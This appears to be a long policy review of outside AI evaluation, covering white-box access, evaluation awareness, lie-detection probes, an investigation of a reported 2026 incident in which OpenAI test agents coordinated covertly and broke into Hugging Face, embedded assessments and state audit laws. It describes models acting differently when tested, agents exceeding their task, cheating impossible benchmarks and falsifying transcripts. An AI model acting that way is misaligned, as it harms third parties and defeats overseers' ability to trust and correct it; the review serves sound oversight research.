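Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an audit based only on inputs and outputs cannot be rigorous, partly because a tester can try so few of the possible inputs. The clearest example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹² possibilities, and a tester who tries a million of them has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. With access to gradients, she can see which changes to the input move the model towards the behaviour she is looking for, and use them to direct her search instead of guessing.

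They also wanted evaluators to be able to fine-tune models. They argued that limited access makes reassuring results less reliable, though a dangerous answer is real however little access the tester had.

In 2026 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, gave a newer reason for deeper access, which is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested (evaluation awareness). If a model behaves better in tests than in use, even a perfectly conducted black-box test will misrepresent how it behaves in use. Its *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models whose reasoning has included speculation about being in a test.

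Awareness of being tested made OpenAI's o3 look safer than it was. When Apollo and OpenAI edited the model's reasoning to remove remarks about being tested, the share of cases in which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. An evaluator who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of it. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to activations, in addition to the chain of thought, fine-tuning and model versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks for "steerable endpoints", which would let an evaluator suppress the internal pattern linked to awareness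 and see whether the model then behaves worse. More generally, outside evaluators should get whatever the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

There is strong evidence that evaluation awareness distorts tests, but somewhat weaker evidence that outsiders need white-box access to deal with it. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's written reasoning, which ordinary customers don't have, but it did not require access to activations. The evidence that access to activations helps comes from Anthropic's work on its own model, so it shows what a developer's staff can do with years of experience and every internal tool. Apollo tests models before release for the leading developers and would benefit from the access it recommends. The proposal for equal access is the most persuasive part, because a developer that relied on activations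 to judge its model safe can hardly call them irrelevant to anyone checking that judgement.

### What extra access, data and computing bought

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much an auditor gains from deeper access, which had mostly been a matter of argument. They set up three artificial audits in which they knew the right answer and could vary the auditor's access, data and compute one at a time. The auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, that learned to do the audit. Access meant how far back from the model's output towards its input the probe could read. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts, and compute meant the size of the probe.

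**Fairness.** The first audit estimated how differently a model treats two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models that give each person a score between 0 and 1, and defined the gap as

gap = |average score in group A − average score in group B|.

A larger probe reduced the error in the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap depends only on outputs, and the main difficulty is averaging enough of them. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, the typical error in the gap is 0.3 for an auditor with two people per group and 0.06 for one with 50, even if neither sees inside the model.

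**Manipulation.** In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. A lender might do this by reporting the decision for another applicant. The researchers scored the probe by AUC, the measure used for Epic's sepsis model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With access only to the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5, however much data or compute it had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, access to the layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, additional queries helped little.

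The third audit tested whether a probe could detect lies in the replies of four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's AUC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 scored by a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the AUC was 0.98.

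The lies in the training data came from models instructed to lie. When Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on other kinds of lies, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access, and to about chance for one kind. More access or data sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned to recognise the instruction to lie.

This is a problem for using activations to expose a deceptive model, because an auditor has to train a detector on lies she can produce on demand, and those may not resemble the lies she is worried about. But the study tested only one family of detectors and none of the attacks or fine-tuning that Casper and colleagues had in mind, so it does not show that white-box access is useless for this purpose. Two of the three audits also used tiny models. Many of the plotted results are the best of 64 runs, so a real auditor with one attempt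 would probably do worse.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes make up for missing access with more data or compute. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful, since no amount of documentation will reveal a well-hidden backdoor. The experiments support each view for different questions. A regulator checking a hiring tool for bias should ask for thousands of queries before it argues for access to the model's hidden layers, but a regulator that suspects the company of faking the answers needs that access.

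### What evaluators get now

Developers usually give outside evaluators much less access than the Code describes. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had allowed more than 20 business days, and of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but seldom enough to build a new test, debug it and rerun it.

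Developers have sometimes gone further on particular points. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune its models on their own data. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, and details of the filters' design and known weaknesses, so that the institutes could look for ways around them. OpenAI also gave METR a useful assurance that the non-profit's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, though METR had to take this on trust.

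Under agreements reached in May 2026, the US government can test models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. Under Charnock and colleagues' classification, this is still black-box access, so by itself it would not let testers check whether a model had recognised the test and was deliberately underperforming.

### The developers' case for limiting access

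Theft is the developers' most serious objection. A company can close a stolen account or replace a stolen password, but it can't retrieve a stolen model. Thieves could then remove its safeguards by further training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Every outside organisation with deep access is another way in. If each of ten evaluators had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one would be

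1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%.

A small non-profit also can't defend itself as well as a large technology company, so attackers may prefer to target the evaluator instead of the developer. Because access to unreleased weights creates a security risk, the Code tells developers to limit the number of people with direct access to them and to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read them.

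Even partial access can reveal trade secrets. In its last step, a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Suppose the list has 8,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 words. Because the model calculates every score from the same 8,000 numbers, the sets of scores from different questions can contain only 8,000 independent patterns. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can count these patterns and learn the length of the list, known as the width of the network, which the company may have kept secret. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work by Nicholas Carlini and others on such attacks, and other studies that suggest gradients could reveal more. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

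A helpful-only model poses a different risk because people can do harm with it without stealing it. A malicious employee of an evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could leave its answers about pathogens on a laptop.

Developers also reasonably object to the time outside testing takes. It occupies engineers who know the model, and a month of it can delay a release. If the developer keeps improving the model during that month, the evaluators will have tested a version that nobody ever uses, as vendors complained about the tests of Rekognition. A shorter test closer to release may be less thorough, but its results may better reflect the product.

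### Testing without handing over the weights

Evaluators don't need a copy of the model for white-box access, though much of the case against such access assumes they would receive one. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and build an interface that returns activations or gradients on request, or runs the evaluator's fine-tuning and gives access to the result. The developer can also log every request, cap the amount of data that leaves, and close the evaluator's accounts when the test ends. These limits make it much harder to reconstruct a model from its outputs, but they don't prevent an evaluator from misusing the data it receives.

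For the most sensitive work, evaluators can work on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues point to industries where outside inspectors routinely work in supervised document rooms, with escorts, personnel checks and no outside devices on the network. The Code allows for testing on a developer's premises or on hardware the developer supplies. AI companies have begun to let outsiders in. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices in 2026, though to investigate an incident, and Goyal and colleagues cite an agreement between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. On-site work protects the weights well, but it makes evaluators depend on the developer for their desks, computers and working hours, and lets the developer see what they look for.

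Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret. A developer that sees the questions in a test of biological weapons skills could train its next model to avoid them, and some government questions are classified. A secure enclave could protect both sides. It is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer loads the encrypted weights, the evaluator loads the encrypted questions, and both first check that the enclave will run only the program they agreed on. The program runs the questions through the model, marks the answers and releases only the score. But without seeing the answers, the evaluator can't check whether the model failed or the test had a bug, so the two sides would have to agree on what else the program may release.

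Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative. A developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its model and later proves, without revealing the weights, that a model with that fingerprint produced certain results. Anyone could then check that the evaluators had tested the same version that customers use, which could settle a recurring dispute over testing.

Neither method is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues write that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. In May 2026, Apollo Research expected isolated test environments to make white-box access safe, but left the details to researchers.

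Developers can offer more access than they do now without waiting for these tools. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is already within reach, and they are probably right about fine-tuning and word probabilities, because some companies have offered both through ordinary interfaces. A company that lets paying customers fine-tune a model has little reason to refuse the same service to an evaluator. Access to activations and gradients is harder to provide because the developer would have to build and secure a new interface. Until someone runs a trial on a closed frontier model, neither side can say how much an evaluator would find through that interface or how much a thief could steal.

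## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About a week later, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

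A tester with a customer account could not have foreseen the incident, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model inside OpenAI's own test environment. Apollo Research cites the incident as one that tests of a finished model could not have caught. Outsiders needed OpenAI to give them access before they could check its description of what had happened.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate the incident. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR also published, gives their findings and the terms they worked under. It came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

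### Six days at OpenAI

The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. According to METR's edition of the report, Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. The team agreed on terms with OpenAI on July 29 and planned to spend two days in its offices. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for two days each time. With each visit they got more data, mainly transcripts, each of which records one agent's actions and raw reasoning.

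| Visit | Transcripts | Share of the relevant activity covered | What the team could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, then 200 more | Unknown | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Roughly 30% | How agents reasoned about ethics, and the main kinds of message they sent |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% | Who wrote and read most messages, and how the agents' joint projects developed |

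If OpenAI had stopped at two days of data, the public would have received a report based on less than a third of the evidence. The team asked for broader data on August 3 but offered to go ahead without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option at first because collecting the data would take time, but it assembled the larger set after the second draft showed how much was missing. The team's right to publish limitations probably helped, since OpenAI could see which gaps the team would otherwise disclose.

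On the third visit the team could also check whether its set of transcripts was nearly complete. OpenAI had supplied about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, many of them fragments of files. The team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a particular agent. The team concluded that the agents in its transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. For 99 matches out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%, so the sample supports a slightly weaker claim.

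This check makes it hard for OpenAI to leave out an important agent unnoticed, because it would also have had to remove that agent's messages from the board. The check works less well for an agent that never used the board, since OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for signs of board use.

### Dates, questions and a missing model

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. Nearly everything the team read dated from July 7 or later, and the team saw only one transcript from before July 6.

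These dates let the team reconstruct the attack in detail, but not determine how the behaviour began or where it ended. OpenAI staff had said publicly that agents were using similar message boards during training from May onwards, and agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The team could not confirm that June 26 was the first time a model had gained such access.

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

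- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the benchmark contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions closely resemble ones METR had proposed in July. OpenAI requested the last one, whose answer could shift some of the blame from the model to the test. It was still worth asking, because the benchmark's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be solved in the intended way, and the team found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

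The agreement left out three other subjects from METR's list: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the company's plans to prevent another. Someone who wants to know whether a similar incident could happen again would learn more from those subjects than from most of the seven questions.

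The agents' raw reasoning let the team correct many press reports, which had described an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers. The team had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their main motive. It classified about 60% as trying to learn how the test was scored and about 30% as looking for solutions or other agents' work. Some agents had both motives, and the team had no time to check the classifications carefully.

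About 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, which the team could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. So the team could read what the model had done but could not change the task or the instructions to see whether it would act differently.

### Free computing and an unreliable assistant

METR and Redwood took no payment, but they accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. They needed the credits because most transcripts were many millions of tokens long. If the average was five million, the 1,300 transcripts would hold 6.5 billion tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 37 years to read them nonstop.

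OpenAI also raised the team's limit for sending text to its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. One pass through 6.5 billion tokens would take 2.7 hours at the first rate and about 16 minutes at the second. The team made 12 such passes, each looking for a different behaviour, so the higher limit could have saved more than a day of a six-day investigation.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, did most of this reading. It made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that the act was either. The team checked what it could by hand and found no case of the model lying, but could not rule this out.

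The free credits created a non-financial weakness, because an investigator who accepts only the developer's computing may end up using the developer's model to examine that model's own conduct. Running a sample of transcripts through another company's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might have objected to sending its secrets to a rival.

The records were also slightly unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that agents had falsified as experiments, which the team learned only on its third visit. The team thinks larger falsifications are unlikely, because if there were any, it would expect to have found some of intermediate size too, and it found none.

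### Redactions and the limit of thirty excerpts

OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the team made changes in response.

The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty to protect its intellectual property, so the team paraphrased others and labeled the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

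The thirty excerpts show that agents knew the attack was outside their task, but an outsider can't use them to judge how typical that was, or to check a paraphrase where the exact wording affects what the agent seems to have intended. In some places the team itself was unsure what the original meant. Outsiders also can't reproduce the analysis, because the transcripts remain private.

As a partial remedy, the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement about what was important.

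### What the press and a senator said about the scope

The investigation formally covered 18 days, from June 26. Forlini (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at July 7 to July 13. The shorter period is a fair description of the evidence, because METR told Fortune that the transcripts focused on those dates.

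On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the investigation. Citing *The New York Times*, Blumenthal (2026) said that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit", given the investigators data on only one week and limited their other access. He asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested.

OpenAI dictated the dates, but "dictated" is too strong a word for the questions, most of which resembled METR's own. The complaint about access leaves out the two later visits and the thousand extra transcripts. Calling the investigation an "audit" gives OpenAI too much credit, because the team did not check the company against any standard. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover confirming the report's claims.

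Blumenthal had better evidence that the period was too narrow. He pointed to nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had since found on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. If so, the agents were already communicating without authorisation before the period that METR and Redwood could examine, and a question about broader patterns would have covered that communication. Blumenthal also has a bill that would make independent audits mandatory, and the limits of a voluntary investigation help his case for it.

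### The investigators' defence and their admission

METR and Redwood acknowledged most of these limits but still called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. They wrote that OpenAI's staff had been forthcoming during a busy period and had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They also valued joining while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way.

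In a footnote, they added that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They were aware while writing that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. But they said they stood by their substantive claims.

This admission is to the authors' credit, but it gives readers reason to trust some parts of the report more than others. Wanting another invitation is unlikely to have changed a count of messages, but it could have affected the report's emphasis, its tone, or an overall verdict such as "excellent precedent". The authors did not say which decisions they had in mind, so readers cannot correct for them.

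Refusing payment does little to solve this problem. An organisation that studies unreleased models needs access to them as much as it needs money, and only the companies can grant that access. Investigators can worry about losing future access even if a company never threatens to withhold it.

### Publication terms in METR's other work

METR had worked with OpenAI under stricter terms two months earlier. In June, it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post (METR, 2026). The review of gpt-oss in 2025 also needed OpenAI's approval.

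The terms of the August investigation were closer to those of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. For that report, METR studied the risk that AI agents would act against the wishes of the companies using them internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR opened the report with much the same assurance as in August, that no company had removed information important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

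A company with the right to approve the whole text can block a conclusion, or delay publication until the author softens it. If the company can only redact, the author controls the conclusion, but the company can still remove the evidence for it. The public assurance limits this risk, because the company can expect the author to disclose the removal of anything important.

The Frontier Risk Report had a protection that the August investigation lacked, because four companies took part and METR could compare them instead of depending on a single host. If one company had withdrawn or redacted heavily, the contrast with the other three would have embarrassed it.

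### What METR says investigators need

In July, before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026), METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The table compares the access METR asked for with the access the team had in August.

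| METR wants investigators to | In the August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | The team could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Read complete transcripts or use the original environments | It had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
| Interview staff | It spoke in some depth with nine researchers |
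| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Training was outside the agreed questions |
| Remove parts of the training data and measure the effect, for the most thorough investigations | Training was outside the agreed questions |

Investigators need to run the model because transcripts are poor evidence of causes. Suppose they give the research model 200 impossible tasks and 200 solvable ones, with the same tools and time. If it breaks out of its environment in 60 of the impossible tasks and two of the solvable ones, impossible tasks are probably the main trigger, and a benchmark without them would prevent most breakouts. If the counts are 60 and 50, whether a task is impossible makes little difference, and the model itself needs fixing.

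OpenAI's own figures point towards the first case. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the hardest 22%, according to Forlini. A task in that group was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 0.22) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 0.78) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as any other task. But agents may discuss hard tasks more simply because they spend longer on them. OpenAI also found that the worst behaviour occurred when agents had a great deal of time as well as a task that might be impossible. An experiment could vary one of these at a time.

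METR proposes using an AI model to search the training data for similar incidents, which could show where the tendency came from. If agents in training had often earned rewards after cheating together, that would be a likely cause. The company could test this with an ablation, which means training a model again without those examples and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. An ablation is expensive because it repeats part of the training, but it provides much stronger evidence than a search.

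OpenAI has reasons to be cautious about both requests. A model that has already broken into another company needs very secure isolation before anyone runs it again, and the methods used to train it are among OpenAI's most valuable secrets. The investigators could still design experiments for OpenAI's staff to run on the company's own computers.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation established those basic facts well. No independent team has yet investigated how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies address the cause.

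### Promises of employee-level access

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and then Altman of OpenAI offered far more access. They said they would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or longer, with access to its staff and internal systems. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies presented such evaluators as a first step in a plan to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

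The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied with its open letter on September 18. Besides editorial control and payment that does not depend on findings, the letter asks companies to:

- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements
- let evaluators speak directly to the company's board
- limit redactions to a fixed period and to a few interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security
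- protect evaluators from retaliation, with funding that continues after an unflattering report
- give them the same access as senior staff who do comparable work

The August investigation would have failed on at least two of these. The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems for it, as a senior employee could. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not public, even if it fell under none of the Forum's protected interests. The letter's signatories, who all signed in a personal capacity, include Joy Buolamwini, who had audited Rekognition, and a member of METR's policy staff.

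Brookings responded to the promises by warning that access is not evidence, and asked how to make sure the results are useful. The August investigation had this problem. After its first visit to OpenAI's offices, the team had spoken to researchers and read transcripts but could draw no firm conclusion. It became more confident once it could measure how much of the activity it had seen. Access to a company's offices and staff is much less useful than it seems if evaluators can't check whether the data is complete.

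Access also has to last long enough. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. It suggests starting with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. All three were relevant to the Hugging Face attack.

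On September 22, OpenAI published what it wants from safety assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company had named four areas and seven principles, which include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how a company supervised its agents, because publishing that finding would do little to help an attacker.

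### The November pilots

On November 16 OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether anyone would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
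- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two also plan a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

METR's assignment fills the most important gap in the August investigation. METR will have records from the training run and be able to query versions of the model saved during training, so it can study how misbehaviour develops and run its own experiments. It sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI chose which run it may study.

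Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives enough detail to compare one of these arrangements with the Forum's letter.

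| The Forum's condition | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends |
| Several organisations | OpenAI chose four |
| Redactions only for a few protected interests | OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
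| Protection from retaliation and secure funding | Transluce lists no such protection among the terms |
| Access like that of senior staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts; Transluce says this is not "employee-level" access |

The rule on internal-only models is the most serious restriction. An internal-only model powered about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but not the public.

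Apollo's terms are better in one respect, since OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But they are stricter about what employees say in conversation, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In August, METR and Redwood reported that several OpenAI researchers had told them the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Under Apollo's terms, publishing this would have required OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

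AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do. He notes that OpenAI described the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Anthropic, which made its promise first, has an agreement with Accenture.

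OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce would have broader and deeper access, but the two have not settled the details. Meanwhile, Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

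## Audits required by law in Illinois and California

No American law required OpenAI to let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California passed two laws about auditors in September, but neither requires developers to hire one.

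### What an Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that built an equally capable model with less computing would be exempt, as would a start-up that passed the computing threshold but had too little revenue.

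From January 1, 2028, each of these companies must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the company to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which is its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

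The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects unreleased weights, manages the models it uses internally, and decides when a model's abilities have become dangerous. Illinois leaves that threshold to the company. Section 10 also requires a public report with each new model and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor checks compliance with those rules too.

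The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect its secrets, it may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess its internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can.

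The state may also see only a redacted report, because the Act lets the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency request access subject to the same redactions. But the Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, so the legislature evidently expected them to obtain some.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

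### Whether the auditor may run the model

The Act's audit rules do not mention running a model, fine-tuning it or otherwise changing it. They do not define "materials", but the references to unredacted versions, copying and note-taking suggest that it means documents. An auditor could argue that some promises, such as one that a filter blocks 99% of requests for weapons instructions, are impossible to check without running the model. The company could answer that its own test records are enough, and the Act provides no quick way to settle the disagreement.

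Suppose a company promises in its framework to ask every new model 200 questions about nerve agents, and to hold back any model that answers more than half correctly. A new model answers 80 correctly, and the company releases it. The auditor finds the questions, the score and the signed approval, and reports that the company complied with its framework. But the company did not fine-tune the model before the test. An evaluator who fine-tuned it first might have got 130 correct answers, and the auditor's report would still be accurate.

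A compliance audit can catch a company that skipped its test, changed the pass mark afterwards or ignored the result. Outsiders would rarely be able to discover these failures otherwise. But each company chooses how demanding its framework is, so a company that makes vague promises can pass more easily than one that makes exact promises. Publishing the framework helps a little, because critics can compare it with rival companies' frameworks.

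The Act encourages outside testing indirectly. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If a company promises an outside evaluator four weeks with a helpful-only model, the auditor can therefore check that the evaluator got that time. Lending a model to evaluators also does not count as deploying it, so early testing does not trigger the duty to publish a report. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by making outside tests of the model itself the default.

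### California's verification organisations

California's SB 813 creates an official status for AI auditors. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must disclose the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency will consider their expertise and their independence from the companies they assess, and must set out procedures for suspending or ending a designation. A designated organisation may charge a company market rates, but the fee must not depend on the result.

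No developer has to hire one of these organisations. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records an earlier version of the bill that gave developers a strong incentive to hire one. If a state-approved body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The change was sensible because companies would have looked for the most lenient certifier, but it gives them less reason to pay for an audit.

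Connecticut stayed closer to the original idea. It will approve up to five organisations in a pilot, and companies they verify can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing AI auditors, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

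### Who has to register under AB 1405

The second California law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law bans unregistered people from conducting a "covered AI audit" starting on January 1, 2029. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for these laws, overstates the ban when it writes that the law prohibits any unregistered person from conducting an AI audit.

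| Tester | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A firm hired to check that a developer follows the safety framework California law requires | Yes |
| An academic who measures whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice | No |
| A journalist who repeats the ACLU's face-matching test | No |
| Volunteers who look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards | Almost certainly not |
| A university group that tests whether a safeguard required by state law works, and publishes the result | Probably not, but the text is unclear |

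The law's ban applies to any "person", so it may cover people who test AI systems for their own purposes, even though the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party". Most academics, journalists and volunteers are safe because they measure what a system does and do not audit a company's internal controls.

The university group in the last row is harder to classify because a safeguard could count as a "system" needed for compliance. The rest of the law seems to be written for professional engagements, since registered auditors must give the audited company a report and show a registration number in advertisements. This supports a narrow reading, but the law doesn't explicitly exempt research or journalism. The agency can write regulations and could settle the question in one sentence before 2029.

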